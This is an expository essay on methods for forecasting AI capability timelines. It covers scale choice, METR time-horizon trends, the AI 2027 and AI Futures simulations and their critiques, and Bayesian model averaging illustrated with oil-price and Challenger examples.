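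An observer could describe this progress as linear, exponential or saturating, depending on the scale. On a benchmark with a steepness of 1, the log-odds of the score rise by 0.55 each year, which is linear growth. The odds themselves multiply by 1.73 a year, which is exponential growth. The score follows an S-curve, taking eight years to rise from 10% to 90% and moving fastest in the middle.

In general, if $x(t)$ is capability on one scale and $y = g(x)$ is the same capability on another, the curvature of the new trend is

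$$y'' = g''(x)\,(x')^2 + g'(x)\,x''$$

When $x$ rises in a straight line, $x''$ is zero and the second term vanishes. Any bend in $y$ then comes from the first term, which depends on how the scale is curved. Adding a constant or changing the unit leaves $g''$ at zero and keeps a straight line straight, but taking a logarithm or a square bends it.

Suppose an AI developer's best system scores 10, 20 and 30 in three successive years, and the level of interest is 60. Steady gains of 10 points would reach it three years after the last score. A second analyst squares each score and divides by 10, which turns the scores into 10, 40 and 90 and the threshold into 360. Both scales rank the systems in the same order and put the same ones above the threshold. But on the second scale the yearly gain grows from 30 points to 50, and if the analyst extends the latest gain, the threshold is 5.4 years away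 instead of three. The date would be the same on both scales if the analyst also transformed the shape of the trend. Forecasters tend to start with a straight line on whatever scale they have, so the scale acts like a hidden prior on the trend's shape.

Reports of acceleration share this dependence. Epoch AI examined four capability metrics, including its own index, and found that several had clearly accelerated around when reasoning systems arrived in 2024. It cautioned that the benchmarks mostly cover programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check and reinforcement learning works well, so other abilities may not have sped up as much.

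METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed also relies partly on such an index. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the baseline is March 2024 to October 2025 and that the interval runs from about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, the central estimate rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 when recent internal AI systems were added to the public ones. With public systems alone, one can still argue for a single jump followed by growth at the old rate. The interval describes uncertainty about the slope on one index, but a nonlinear rescaling of that index would change the ratio itself. METR also had other evidence, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of what the evaluators had found most informative.

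Equal steps on the index may not have equal effects, either. In Davidson (2026), *Updates from METR report*, a moderate rise in the index accompanies a large increase in the useful research labour that AI provides. A forecaster interested in automated research could measure that labour directly, and would probably find a steeper trend than the index's.

Even within METR's framework, a different definition of the horizon changes the trend. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* defines the horizon as the task length at which an AI system becomes less reliable than humans, instead of the length at which its success rate falls to a fixed level such as 50%. An AI system that matches people at every task length therefore has an infinite horizon. As a system's success curve approaches the human one, the point where they cross moves rapidly towards longer tasks, so ordinary-looking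 test results can produce a horizon of about 845,000 years. The writer argues that trends at a fixed success rate probably understate progress towards human-level performance. A stronger human baseline changed the horizons considerably but moved the estimated date of human-level performance only from early to late 2026.

### Whether capability has units at all

In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026), Gregory Lewis argues that questions about the speed of AI progress need an interval scale, on which one more unit always means the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius always means the same amount of warming, and that no such scale exists for AI capability. A small gain on a benchmark can correspond to a large gain in what an AI system can do, or the reverse. For tasks such as making scientific breakthroughs, the first occasional successes would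 be transformative and later gains in reliability would matter much less. Benchmarks can usually show that one AI system is better than another, but not how many times better. On this view, nobody can currently test the claim that "AI is improving exponentially" or the claim that "AI is hitting a wall".

This objection only partly applies to forecasts of a date. Whether an AI system has passed a threshold depends only on order, so the answer is the same on any scale that ranks AI systems correctly. If the threshold is a recognisable task, such as completing a month-long software project, the date when AI systems first manage it does not depend on the units of the scale.

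Extrapolation still requires the steps on the scale to be equal in some sense, and the best defence of that assumption is empirical. A scale on which past progress has been regular is useful for prediction even if its units have no deeper meaning. METR's time horizons have grown regularly on a log scale for years. This defence holds only while the regularity continues, and it is weakest for distant thresholds, where the conversion from human time to difficulty is unknown and past regularity is the only evidence.

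As a partial remedy, Nguyen and Fithian suggest anchoring ability to something with meaning outside the test, in this case human time, and then checking the anchor. On METR's software tasks, human time does predict overall which tasks AI systems fail, but equal jumps in horizon don't mean the same thing at different lengths for the 2–30 minute range. In other fields the anchor may fail. They cite earlier METR work that found only a weak link between human time and AI success on video-understanding tasks, and a 2026 study by Matthias Mertens and colleagues with a similar finding for a broad range of paid work.

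Lewis's objection is therefore a serious problem for statements such as "twice as much progress as last year", which compare the sizes of steps, but less of a problem for forecasting a crossing date a few doublings ahead on a scale with a good record.

### METR's November 2026 update

By early 2026, METR's task suite could barely separate the leading AI systems. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 spans 3.6 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at the current pace. Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that it had become very hard to tell different capability levels apart in this range.

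Kinniment and colleagues responded in November with an updated chart and a separate capability index, the MCI. According to Newsroom America, the update adds tasks that are more open-ended and tasks that take people far longer than those in the original suite. The longer tasks made it possible to estimate a horizon of about a working week. They also provide the first evidence of how human time relates to difficulty beyond 30 hours. On tasks that a computer can check, growth is still exponential, with the doubling time of 3.6 months that Faisal reported.

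In late 2026, OpenAI published data on perplexity, a measure of how well an AI system predicts text. The data broke from their earlier trend, but the MCI and the Epoch index did not break from theirs. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a possible explanation that METR published on 5 December, in a note with less review than its usual reports. The explanation is that AI systems differ in how well they use additional output. Capability tests often let a system write at length before it answers, so one system could predict text better than another and yet gain less from thinking longer.

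If METR's explanation is right, perplexity and capability differ by more than a rescaling like the one in the numerical example above. Squaring scores never changes the order in which they rank AI systems, but perplexity and capability may rank the systems differently. If they do, no transformation of one axis would turn its trend into the other's, so a forecaster has to choose the measure closest to the outcome of interest.

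The results on judgment were weaker. AI systems were worse than people at rating philosophical arguments, and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. But Newsroom America also reports that newer AI systems such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The two findings on evaluation design may differ because one is a count of useful evaluations, which stayed at zero, and the other is a graded rating, which rose. If so, a forecaster who had only the count would see no trend.

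Matt Putz of METR expects that trends on hard-to-verify tasks will remain difficult to establish. This limits any forecast of automated AI research, because research includes choosing what to investigate, and few tests measure that. A precise posterior for verifiable tasks therefore adds only limited information to such forecasts.

### Benchmark tasks and real work

AI developers have begun to publish results on their own employees' work, which give a more direct comparison. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) estimates that in October OpenAI's agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The 50% horizon on OpenAI's research tasks is therefore around two to four hours, while the frontier horizon on METR's tasks is about 40 hours, or 10 to 20 times as long.

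Success also varied greatly with the type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves AI systems to users. A single horizon doesn't show these differences. AI would reach any given threshold much later for an organisation that mostly needs serving code than for one that mostly needs training runs monitored.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons at an 80% success rate and finds a larger gap. Estimates on METR's scale are 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. Naam converted Epoch index scores into METR-style horizons, so any error in that conversion carries over to the ratios. The comparison also relies on 80% horizons, which Barry found to be more sensitive than 50% horizons to the choice of curve. Both comparisons still show a gap in the same direction, which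 agrees with OpenAI's statement that its AI systems do worse on employees' tasks than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original suite.

Whether the gap is constant matters more for a forecast than how large it is. A constant ratio delays every crossing date by the same amount, as in the case above where $g$ is zero. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. If he is right, the doubling time for real work is longer and the delay increases with every doubling.

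The rise from 23% to 46%, an increase of 1.05 in log-odds, points to faster growth. Dividing this increase by the steepness $\beta$ of the success curve gives the growth in the logarithm of the horizon. If $\beta$ is 1, the horizon on OpenAI's tasks grew by 1.5 doublings in seven months, or one every 4.6 months. If $\beta$ is 0.6, roughly its value for Claude Opus 4.6 on METR's tasks, the doubling time is 2.8 months. METR's 3.6 months lies between the two. The calculation assumes that employees delegated the same mix of tasks in October as in March. This is doubtful, since people tend to delegate harder work as AI systems improve. If the tasks did get harder, the true pace would be faster still. Naam's figures cover a shorter period and use a stricter success rate, so reliability may have improved more slowly than the ability to succeed about half the time.

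If the gap at 50% stays at 10 to 20 times, performance on real work is 3.3 to 4.3 doublings behind performance on METR's tasks. The trend reaches month-long benchmark tasks in July 2027. At 3.6 months per doubling, month-long tasks of the kind OpenAI's researchers do would follow between July and October 2028. If the doubling time for real work were 4.6 months, that date would fall between early and mid-2029.

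## The AI 2027 and AI Futures simulations

A fitted curve leaves out the causes of progress, so it can't show how a trend would change if AI systems took over much of the research behind it. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published a simulation that includes this effect. It accompanied *AI 2027*, a fictional month-by-month account of how superhuman AI might arrive. The simulation samples parameters and counts crossings as in the worked example above, but forecasters chose most of the distributions by judgement instead of fitting them, after looking at METR's data and other evidence.

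In Bayesian terms, the draws come from a prior. The crossing probability is

$$P(T \le t) = \int \mathbf{1}[T(\theta) \le t]\;\pi(\theta)\,d\theta$$

where $\theta$ is a complete set of parameters and $\pi(\theta)$ is the weight the forecaster gives it. The term in bold is 1 if that set crosses the threshold by time $t$ and 0 otherwise. The formula has no likelihood, so a draw that implies an implausible past can count as much as one that reproduces it, unless the forecaster notices the problem while choosing the distributions.

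### The time-horizon method of 2025

The forecast was for a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. Two forecasters, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, each chose their own parameters. The simpler of their two methods extends METR's 80% time horizon from four inputs:

- The starting horizon was exactly 15 minutes, with no uncertainty.
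- The doubling time had a median of 4.5 months and an 80% range of about 2.5 to 9 months.
- The target horizon, at which an AI system would count as a superhuman coder, had a median of 10 years for Lifland and 1.5 months for Jurkovic.
- The trend was superexponential in 45% of the draws, slower than exponential in 10% and exponential in the rest.

The range for the doubling time is much wider than METR's bootstrap interval. A forecaster who sets a range by judgement can include doubts about whether the recent pace will last.

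In the superexponential draws, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes $T_0$ and each later one takes a fraction $\alpha$ less time than the last, then $n$ doublings take

$$T_0\left[1 + (1-\alpha) + \dots + (1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right] = T_0\,\frac{1-(1-\alpha)^n}{\alpha}$$

As $n$ increases, $(1-\alpha)^n$ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches $T_0/\alpha$. With a first doubling of 4.5 months and an $\alpha$ of 0.1, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months. Solving for the horizon $h$ at time $t$ gives

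$$h(t) = h_0\left(1 - \frac{\alpha t}{T_0}\right)^{-k}, \qquad k = \frac{\ln 2}{-\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

where $h_0$ is the starting horizon. Here $k$ is about 6.6, so the horizon grows roughly 96-fold each time the remaining time to the 45-month limit halves. The table shows how long the two median targets take on each shape, counting 2,000 working hours a year.

| Target for the 80% horizon | Doublings from 15 minutes | Exponential | Superexponential |
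|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 10.0 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |

The forecasters' disagreement about the target moves the date by more than two years on the exponential trend but only eight months on the superexponential trend, so the choice of trend shape matters more than the choice of target.

The simulation then shortened these times to account for AI systems speeding up research. Each simulated day produced more than a day's worth of progress, and the speedup grew as AI systems improved. So even the draws labelled exponential grew faster than exponentially in calendar time.

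### titotal's critique and the corrected median

In June 2025, a physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of the simulation. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* rejects most of the criticisms but concedes several errors.

One objection was that the forecasters gave few reasons for choosing this curve. titotal fitted two superexponential curves, each with three parameters, to METR's data and found that they fit almost equally well. By 2030, one had reached an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. The project agreed that many curves fit the data, and Moss later found the same with METR's newer results.

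The simulation also understated uncertainty about the shape of the trend, because every superexponential draw used an $\alpha$ of exactly 10%. With the same starting point and a first doubling of 4.5 months, 10-year tasks are 51 months away if $\alpha$ is 5% and 28 months away if it is 15%. Lifland later added uncertainty about $\alpha$.

titotal also noticed that the starting horizon hardly matters on this curve, since it does not appear in $T_0/\alpha$. If AI systems could manage only 15-nanosecond tasks today, they would need 36 extra doublings, but the curve would reach 10-year tasks only eight months later. On an exponential trend, the delay would be more than 13 years.

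The project replied that a shorter starting horizon should come with a longer first doubling time, because the difficulty of a doubling depends on what AI systems can already do, not on the calendar date. Under this rule, halving the starting horizon adds a doubling of five months ($4.5/0.9$), whereas halving it without changing the doubling time adds less than one month. This resolves the paradox, but it also means that a forecaster who is unsure of the starting horizon must sample it jointly with the doubling time, as with the level and slope of a fitted line. The project doubted that uncertainty about the starting horizon would matter much. By its rule, a factor of two would move the date by four or five months, which is small compared with the other uncertainties.

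titotal found the most consequential error by running the simulation backwards to compare it with the past. In Lifland's median case, AI systems multiplied the speed of research by 1.1 at the start and by 8.5 at the superhuman coder stage. The program interpolated the logarithm of this multiplier, which gives a multiplier of 3.06 at the halfway point. Before the start date, the same rule gives multipliers below 1, which would mean that AI slowed research down. Lifland had meant to subtract 1 from the multiplier before taking the logarithm, so that the interpolation ran from 0.1 to 7.5. With that method, the multiplier is 1.87 at the halfway point and never falls below 1.

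Fixing this mistake delayed the median by nine months. It also made the superexponential curve fit past horizons much better, which the project attributed partly to luck because it had not checked the fit before publication. The exponential curve now fit the earliest AI systems less well, because its doubling time of 4.5 months is shorter than the long-run doubling time.

Another critic, Peter Johnson, found further problems. After the project addressed both sets of criticisms and made a few improvements of its own, Lifland's median for the time-horizon method moved 27 months, from August 2027 to November 2029. That shift is larger than the width of METR's 80% interval for month-long tasks. His probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. More draws would not have revealed the interpolation error, because every draw used the same code.

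The project preferred its second method, which starts from the date when AI systems match the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. The write-up included a logistic curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, but titotal found that the program used dates chosen by the forecasters instead. The project replied that the forecasters had used their judgement to adjust the fitted curve, and it clarified the write-up. Readers who thought the dates came directly from a statistical fit would have overestimated how much they depended on the data.

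titotal and the project also disagree about whether to use such simulations at all. titotal would not base life decisions on a simulation without strong theoretical reasons or a proven match with data, and recommended plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty. The project answered that people can't avoid making assumptions about AI. Law school, for example, is a costly investment that pays off over decades, so someone who ignores AI when deciding whether to go is assuming that it will change little in that time. The project considers an explicit simulation combined with intuition better than intuition alone. Publication let others find the errors, which supports the project's case for writing assumptions down, but the corrections were large enough to support titotal's warning against relying on the resulting dates.

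### Why growth might be superexponential

By December 2025, the project thought it should have given superexponential growth a probability above 45%. Its reasons were mainly theoretical, and it agreed with titotal that the recent speedup in METR's data was weak evidence.

An AI system that is better than humans at tasks of every length could have an infinite time horizon, because no task that humans can do would be too long for it. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if developers can build this system with a finite amount of computing power and research, growth must become faster than exponential at some point. This is the main argument for faster-than-exponential growth, and Kwa and colleagues also made it in METR's original paper.

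The conclusion depends on how success rates change with task length. An AI system's 80% horizon is infinite if its success rate levels off above 80% as tasks get longer, but finite if the rate eventually drops below 80%, no matter how much better than humans the system is. Lifland thinks an infinite horizon is substantially more likely.

To support this view, he imagines human programmers working 100 times faster than normal. If they can make 100 independent attempts at a task and recognise a success, their chance of at least one success is

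$$1 - (1-p)^{100}$$

where $p$ is the chance of success in a single attempt. A value of only 1.6% for $p$ is enough to bring the total to 80%. The calculation assumes that attempts fail independently, but if a task requires an insight that the programmers lack, all 100 attempts may fail together.

Even if the horizon must eventually become infinite, growth could stay close to exponential until well after AI systems pass the threshold of interest. The project expects an earlier, more gradual departure from exponential growth because it considers a sudden change of pace at the end unlikely.

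A second argument for later doublings being easier is that long tasks depend heavily on general skills such as planning, dividing up work and correcting mistakes. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks may take a lot of specialised knowledge, but going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks would mostly take more of the same general skills, and progress in those skills would help with many long tasks at once. titotal doubted this argument because developers have far more examples of short tasks to train on, and a year-long project may require experience that tutorials can't provide.

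The data since 2023 don't clearly favour a continuous bend. Across the three metrics where Epoch AI found acceleration, two separate straight lines predicted unseen data best. This fits a jump to a faster steady pace better than doublings that keep getting easier. It does not rule out a bend at longer horizons than AI systems have reached so far.

### The doubling-difficulty factor

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced its earlier simulation with a single larger one, described in *AI Futures Model* (2025). The forecast date for full automation of coding was about three to five years later than in the earlier simulation, largely because the forecasters now expected less of a research speedup before that point. The new milestone was the "automated coder", the stage at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

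In this simulation, horizons depend on effective compute, which is the computing power used for training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If the first doubling of the horizon requires $\tau$ tenfold increases in effective compute, the second requires $d\tau$, the third $d^2\tau$, and so on. Growth is exponential if $d$ is 1, superexponential if it is lower and subexponential if it is higher. The original 10% reduction corresponds to a $d$ of 0.9. Lifland's median for the new simulation was 0.92.

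A small change in $d$ has a large effect after many doublings. Suppose the 80% horizon is 42 minutes in December 2025, roughly METR's figure at the time, and the target is three work-years, about 13 doublings away. Suppose also that effective compute grows steadily and the first doubling takes 5.5 months, the forecasters' median when they published the simulation.

| $d$ | Time for 13 doublings | Date |
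|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 26 months | early 2028 |
| 0.92 | 45 months | autumn 2029 |
| 1.00 | 72 months | end of 2031 |
| 1.05 | 97 months | early 2034 |

In the full simulation, effective compute doesn't grow at a constant rate. Growth in computing power and staff slows in later years, which delays the late dates further. Changing $d$ alone can therefore move the automated coder's arrival by about two decades.

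With so little data on $d$, Lifland relied on intuition. Before seeing what his answers implied, he estimated how much harder some increases in task length are than others. His comparison of the step from one hour to four hours with the step from one week to four weeks implied a $d$ of about 0.93. His comparison of the weeks step with the step from one year to four years implied about 0.7. These estimates suggest that $d$ isn't constant and that a fixed value makes growth bend too early and too gently. A fixed 0.7 would have matched past data poorly. Lifland looked for a better formula that was similarly simple but did not find one.

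### Kwa's eight-parameter alternative

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* describes a simulation with eight parameters, which Kwa presented in February 2026. He thinks time horizons are too poorly defined to determine $d$, so he left them out and directly estimated the share of AI research and development that AI systems can automate. He also assumed that capability would not grow superexponentially. His median date for AI automating more than 99% of this work was in 2032.

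The simulation has two equations:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{a} C^{z} S^{1-\beta}, \qquad f = \frac{1}{1+e^{-v(\ln CS - \ln E)}}$$

$S$ is the efficiency of AI software, $L$ is the amount of human research labour and $C$ is computing power. $CS$ is the effective compute of the best AI system, $f$ is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and $E$ is the effective compute at which AI can do half of those tasks. The exponents $a$ and $z$ set the returns to labour and computing power, and $\beta$ sets how quickly further software improvements get harder to find.

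Dividing $L$ by $1-f$ reflects the idea that people concentrate on whatever AI cannot yet do. When AI can do 99% of tasks, each remaining task gets 100 times as much human labour. Because extra labour has diminishing returns, this speeds up research by a factor of only about 1.6 to 5 within Kwa's ranges for $a$.

The parameter $v$ sets how quickly better AI leads to more automation. Going from automating half of tasks to automating 99% requires effective compute to grow by a factor of $e^{4.6/v}$. Kwa put $1/v$ between 1.5 and 4.2, so the factor is between about 1,000 and 240 million. He assumed that in January 2026 software efficiency was growing fivefold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold. If that rate stayed constant, the required growth would take between 2.7 and 7.5 years. In his sensitivity analysis, $v$ and $\beta$ had the largest effects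 on the date.

Kwa based the ranges on other forecasts and on asking colleagues, and the whole project took about 15 hours. He gave the parameters independent triangular distributions, each with a most likely value and straight sides that fall to zero at the ends of the range. Values outside the range can't occur, so the earliest and latest possible dates depend on the limits he chose. Because the parameters are drawn independently, any combination of values within the ranges can occur, even one that would not have matched earlier progress. Kwa thought a test against data from before 2026 was probably not feasible, because AI had automated little research by then.

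The simpler simulation makes it easier to see which guesses determine the date. Because it roughly agrees with the larger one, Kwa thinks the project's conclusions are fairly robust. The agreement is limited evidence, since he based his simulation on the project's and used some of the same inputs. But his simulation shows that a forecast of extensive automation in the early 2030s doesn't require horizons to grow superexponentially.

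### Data and judgement in the 2026 updates

In 2026, the AI Futures Project began updating its forecasts roughly every quarter. The table shows Daniel Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median dates for an automated coder.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main new evidence | Main new judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | late 2029 | early 2032 | – | – |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | METR's new suite and three more AI systems | Kokotajlo's lower target horizon |
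| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | Surveys of coding speed, AI revenue | Weights for three methods, final adjustments |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lists the changes made in April. METR's new suite showed faster growth, and the results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 continued the fast trend. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 to 4 months, while Lifland, who had seen the same results, chose 4.5 months. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

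The formula for $d$ gives a rough estimate of each change's effect. With the 13 doublings above and a $d$ of 0.92, a four-month first doubling brings the date forward by about 12 months. Lowering the target to one year then brings it forward by another two or three months. On this simplified calculation, most of Kokotajlo's revision came from the doubling time, which the new measurements strongly influenced, and a smaller part came from a change of opinion about the target.

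*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) described "huge weaknesses" in relying on time horizons. Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does, and forecasters disagree strongly about how superexponential the growth will be. The update added two other ways of estimating when coding will be automated, one based on AI revenue and the other on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers.

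The simplest version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. With an uplift of $u$ now, a target of $u^*$ and a doubling time of $D$, the time left is

$$D \log_2 \frac{u^* - 1}{u - 1}$$

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a target of 20 and a doubling time of five months. That is 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date in May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's employees had implied a doubling time of about two months. The forecasters raised this to 3.5 months to allow for an AI system that was ahead of the usual trend, and Kokotajlo raised his median to five, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower. A doubling time of 3.5 months would have given November 2027. The current uplift is also uncertain. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR considered too low. Starting from 1.2 instead of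 2, with the five-month doubling time, gives May 2029.

When Kokotajlo used the full simulation, the horizon, uplift and revenue methods gave similar dates, which made him somewhat more confident. Because he chose the parameters for all three, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the forecasters may have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views", although they tried not to look at the results before setting their parameters. Lifland did look at the results of the simplified uplift method before setting his parameters for it.

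The forecasters then adjusted the output by hand. Lifland moved his dates later to allow for unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of training data. Brendan Halstead thought the simulation was overconfident and lowered its probability of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%. Kokotajlo moved his date one month earlier because real progress seemed to be at about 75% of the speed in the *AI 2027* story. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) originally put the pace at 65%, and an update revised it to 75%.

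After these adjustments, all three forecasters had their 10th percentile in the first half of 2027, but their 90th percentiles were April 2030 for Kokotajlo, January 2050 for Halstead and October 2070 for Lifland. They used the same simulation and much of the same evidence, so most of this difference comes from judgement. Slower growth in computing power and staff also lengthens the late tail. The AI Futures Project explained to a reader that evidence for later dates can therefore make a forecaster less certain, by spreading the probability over more years.

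The August forecasts also explicitly assumed that AI development would go as fast as technically possible, with no deliberate slowdown. Earlier forecasts had been unclear about this, so some of the change between April and August may be due to a difference in what was being forecast.

### Filtering the draws in November 2026

METR's report on Anthropic gave the forecasters an unexpected data point. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic's capability index rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and has risen by about 29 a year since. METR estimated the ratio of the new rate to the old at 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about test difficulty, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

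If progress is $r$ times as fast as before and AI accounts for a share $s$ of the increase, the speedup due to AI is

$$1 + s(r - 1)$$

With a ratio of 1.9 and an AI share of 80%, this is about 1.7, which matches the figure Lifland and colleagues used. If AI's share were 50%, it would be 1.45. The ratio is a rough measurement, but the share is a judgement.

Less than three months earlier, the probability of a speedup of at least 1.7 in November had been below 4% in Kokotajlo's version of the simulation, and even lower in the other forecasters' versions. The forecasters kept their existing distributions but selected only the draws that matched METR's estimate. Among these, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. When they also required a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026, the median moved later, because most of the selected draws had implied faster growth than from 1.2 to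 1.7 in six months.

This filtering is a simple form of Bayesian updating, so it partly makes up for the missing likelihood. But fewer than 4% of the draws from Kokotajlo's version had a speedup of 1.7 or more. The result therefore depends on the extreme tails of his distributions, and forecasters usually have less reason to choose a particular tail shape than a particular median.

The dates also depend on how closely the filter requires draws to match METR's estimate. Suppose the simulated speedups average 1.25 with a standard deviation of 0.25, so that 3.6% of them are at least 1.7, and the measured 1.7 has a standard error of 0.3. If both distributions are normal, Bayesian updating gives a best estimate of about 1.43. Selecting only draws close to 1.7 would ignore the measurement error and produce earlier dates. But an outcome with a prior probability below 4% also suggests that the distributions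 themselves may be wrong, which is a reason to give them less weight. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the mistake but reached no firm conclusion.

AI 2027's published forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, which assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, is a judgement based on the filtered draws and other methods. One simpler method extended recent progress in research taste, the ability to choose promising experiments, in a straight line. It gave July or September 2027, depending on whether the calculation included parameter uncertainty. Extending employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028. The choice of method therefore changes the date by much more than the two months from including parameter uncertainty in one of them.

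Other readers of METR's report were more cautious. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, put the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. He thought many people should have changed their forecasts months earlier, based on what Anthropic and OpenAI had already disclosed. If he is right, part of the sudden revision in November was a late response to that evidence.

### Causes that a fitted curve cannot separate

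Structural simulations are most useful when a forecaster has information about the causes of progress. Kwa's simulation, for example, assumes that computing power will grow more slowly after 2029, whereas a straight line fitted to past horizons would continue at the old pace, whatever the forecaster believed about future chip supplies. In August, the AI Futures Project added to its simulation the time needed to train new AI systems after an improvement in algorithms. This made very sudden acceleration less likely and lets the project estimate how limits on computing power would affect progress.

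Such a simulation can also include feedback, which Davidson divides into stages: more capable AI systems provide more research labour, the extra labour increases total research effort, and that effort produces more capable systems. He does not think METR's report settles whether extra labour will keep speeding up research, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could become a bottleneck. A simulation can give each stage its own uncertainty, whereas a curve fitted to a capability index shows only their combined effect.

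*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) identifies experiment compute, the computing power companies use to test ideas, as a likely driver of Anthropic's recent speedup. METR had found that growth in training compute explained little of it. Tadepalli adds that evidence of faster AI research does not show that AI will soon match top experts in other fields, where a lack of data may hold it back.

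If AI labour caused most of the speedup, better AI systems would provide more labour, and progress could keep accelerating even if computing power stayed constant. If experiment compute caused most of it, further acceleration would depend on how quickly Anthropic could obtain more chips. A curve fitted to the index would be identical in both cases. A simulation would give different dates, but the forecaster would have to choose how much of the speedup to attribute to AI, and METR's figure of 80% is a guess.

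## Weighting several trend shapes

When the evidence doesn't settle the shape of a trend, a forecaster can give each candidate shape a weight and average the results. The AI Futures Project chose its weights by judgement, making growth superexponential in 45% of its draws. The statistical argument for averaging is older. In *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, Draper (1995) objected to the common practice of searching the data for the best-fitting structure and then treating that structure as known to be true. Intervals calculated this way include uncertainty about the parameters but omit uncertainty about the structure.

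### Oil prices and O-rings

In 1980, 43 economists and energy experts at Stanford University's Energy Modeling Forum forecast world oil prices up to 2020. They ran ten econometric models under 12 scenarios and chose one plausible middle scenario as the reference. Under that scenario, the average forecast for 1986 was about $39 a barrel, and the spread between the ten models implied a 90% range of $27 to $51. The actual price in 1986 was about $13. Draper cites an estimate that governments and companies had invested $500 billion based on forecasts like this one.

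Draper repeated the calculation with all 12 scenarios. He gave the reference scenario a weight of 32% and the others 4% or 8% each, depending on how many unusual conditions they required. He also added a forecasting error for each econometric model, which the group had not estimated. The 90% range widened to $20 to $92. Differences between scenarios accounted for about 40% of the variance, differences between econometric models for another 40%, and forecasting error for the rest.

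The wider distribution was an improvement, but its 1st percentile was $14, so it still gave a price as low as the actual $13 less than a 1% chance. The mean moved further from the actual price, from $39 to $46, because a sudden drop in OPEC production raised the average price to $82 in one scenario and $121 in another. Draper defends the distribution by arguing that it no longer ruled out $13, and that decision-makers who had seen it would have hedged more.

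Draper also reanalysed the risk to the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded after launch on 28 January 1986 when a joint in one of its booster rockets failed. Rubber O-rings sealed these joints. The forecast temperature for the launch was 31°F, but none of the 23 earlier flights had launched below 53°F, so any estimate of the risk was an extrapolation. A 1989 analysis fitted a logistic curve to the earlier flights, with temperature as the only predictor. At 31°F, it gave a mean probability of 0.88 that a joint's primary O-ring would erode, with a 90% interval from 0.5 to 1.

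Draper fitted that curve and five alternatives. Two used a different mathematical form, one added the pressure from leak tests, one added a squared temperature term and one left temperature out. He gave all six equal weights before looking at the data. The flight record reduced the weight of the version without temperature to 0.5%. The other five were almost indistinguishable over the temperatures of past flights, but at 31°F their mean probabilities ranged from 0.54 to 0.97. The weighted mean was still 0.88, but the 90% interval widened to between 0.33 and 1. Almost 30% of the variance came from differences between the six versions. Averaging did not change the practical conclusion that launching was far too risky.

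### The averaging formula

The Challenger calculation is an example of Bayesian model averaging. For trend shapes $S_1, \dots, S_K$ and data $y$, the averaged crossing probability is

$$P(T \le t \mid y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} P(S_k \mid y)\; P(T \le t \mid y, S_k)$$

The last factor is the crossing probability under a single shape, which comes from counting draws as before. The factor in front of it is the shape's weight:

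$$P(S_k \mid y) = \frac{p(y \mid S_k)\,P(S_k)}{\sum_j p(y \mid S_j)\,P(S_j)}$$

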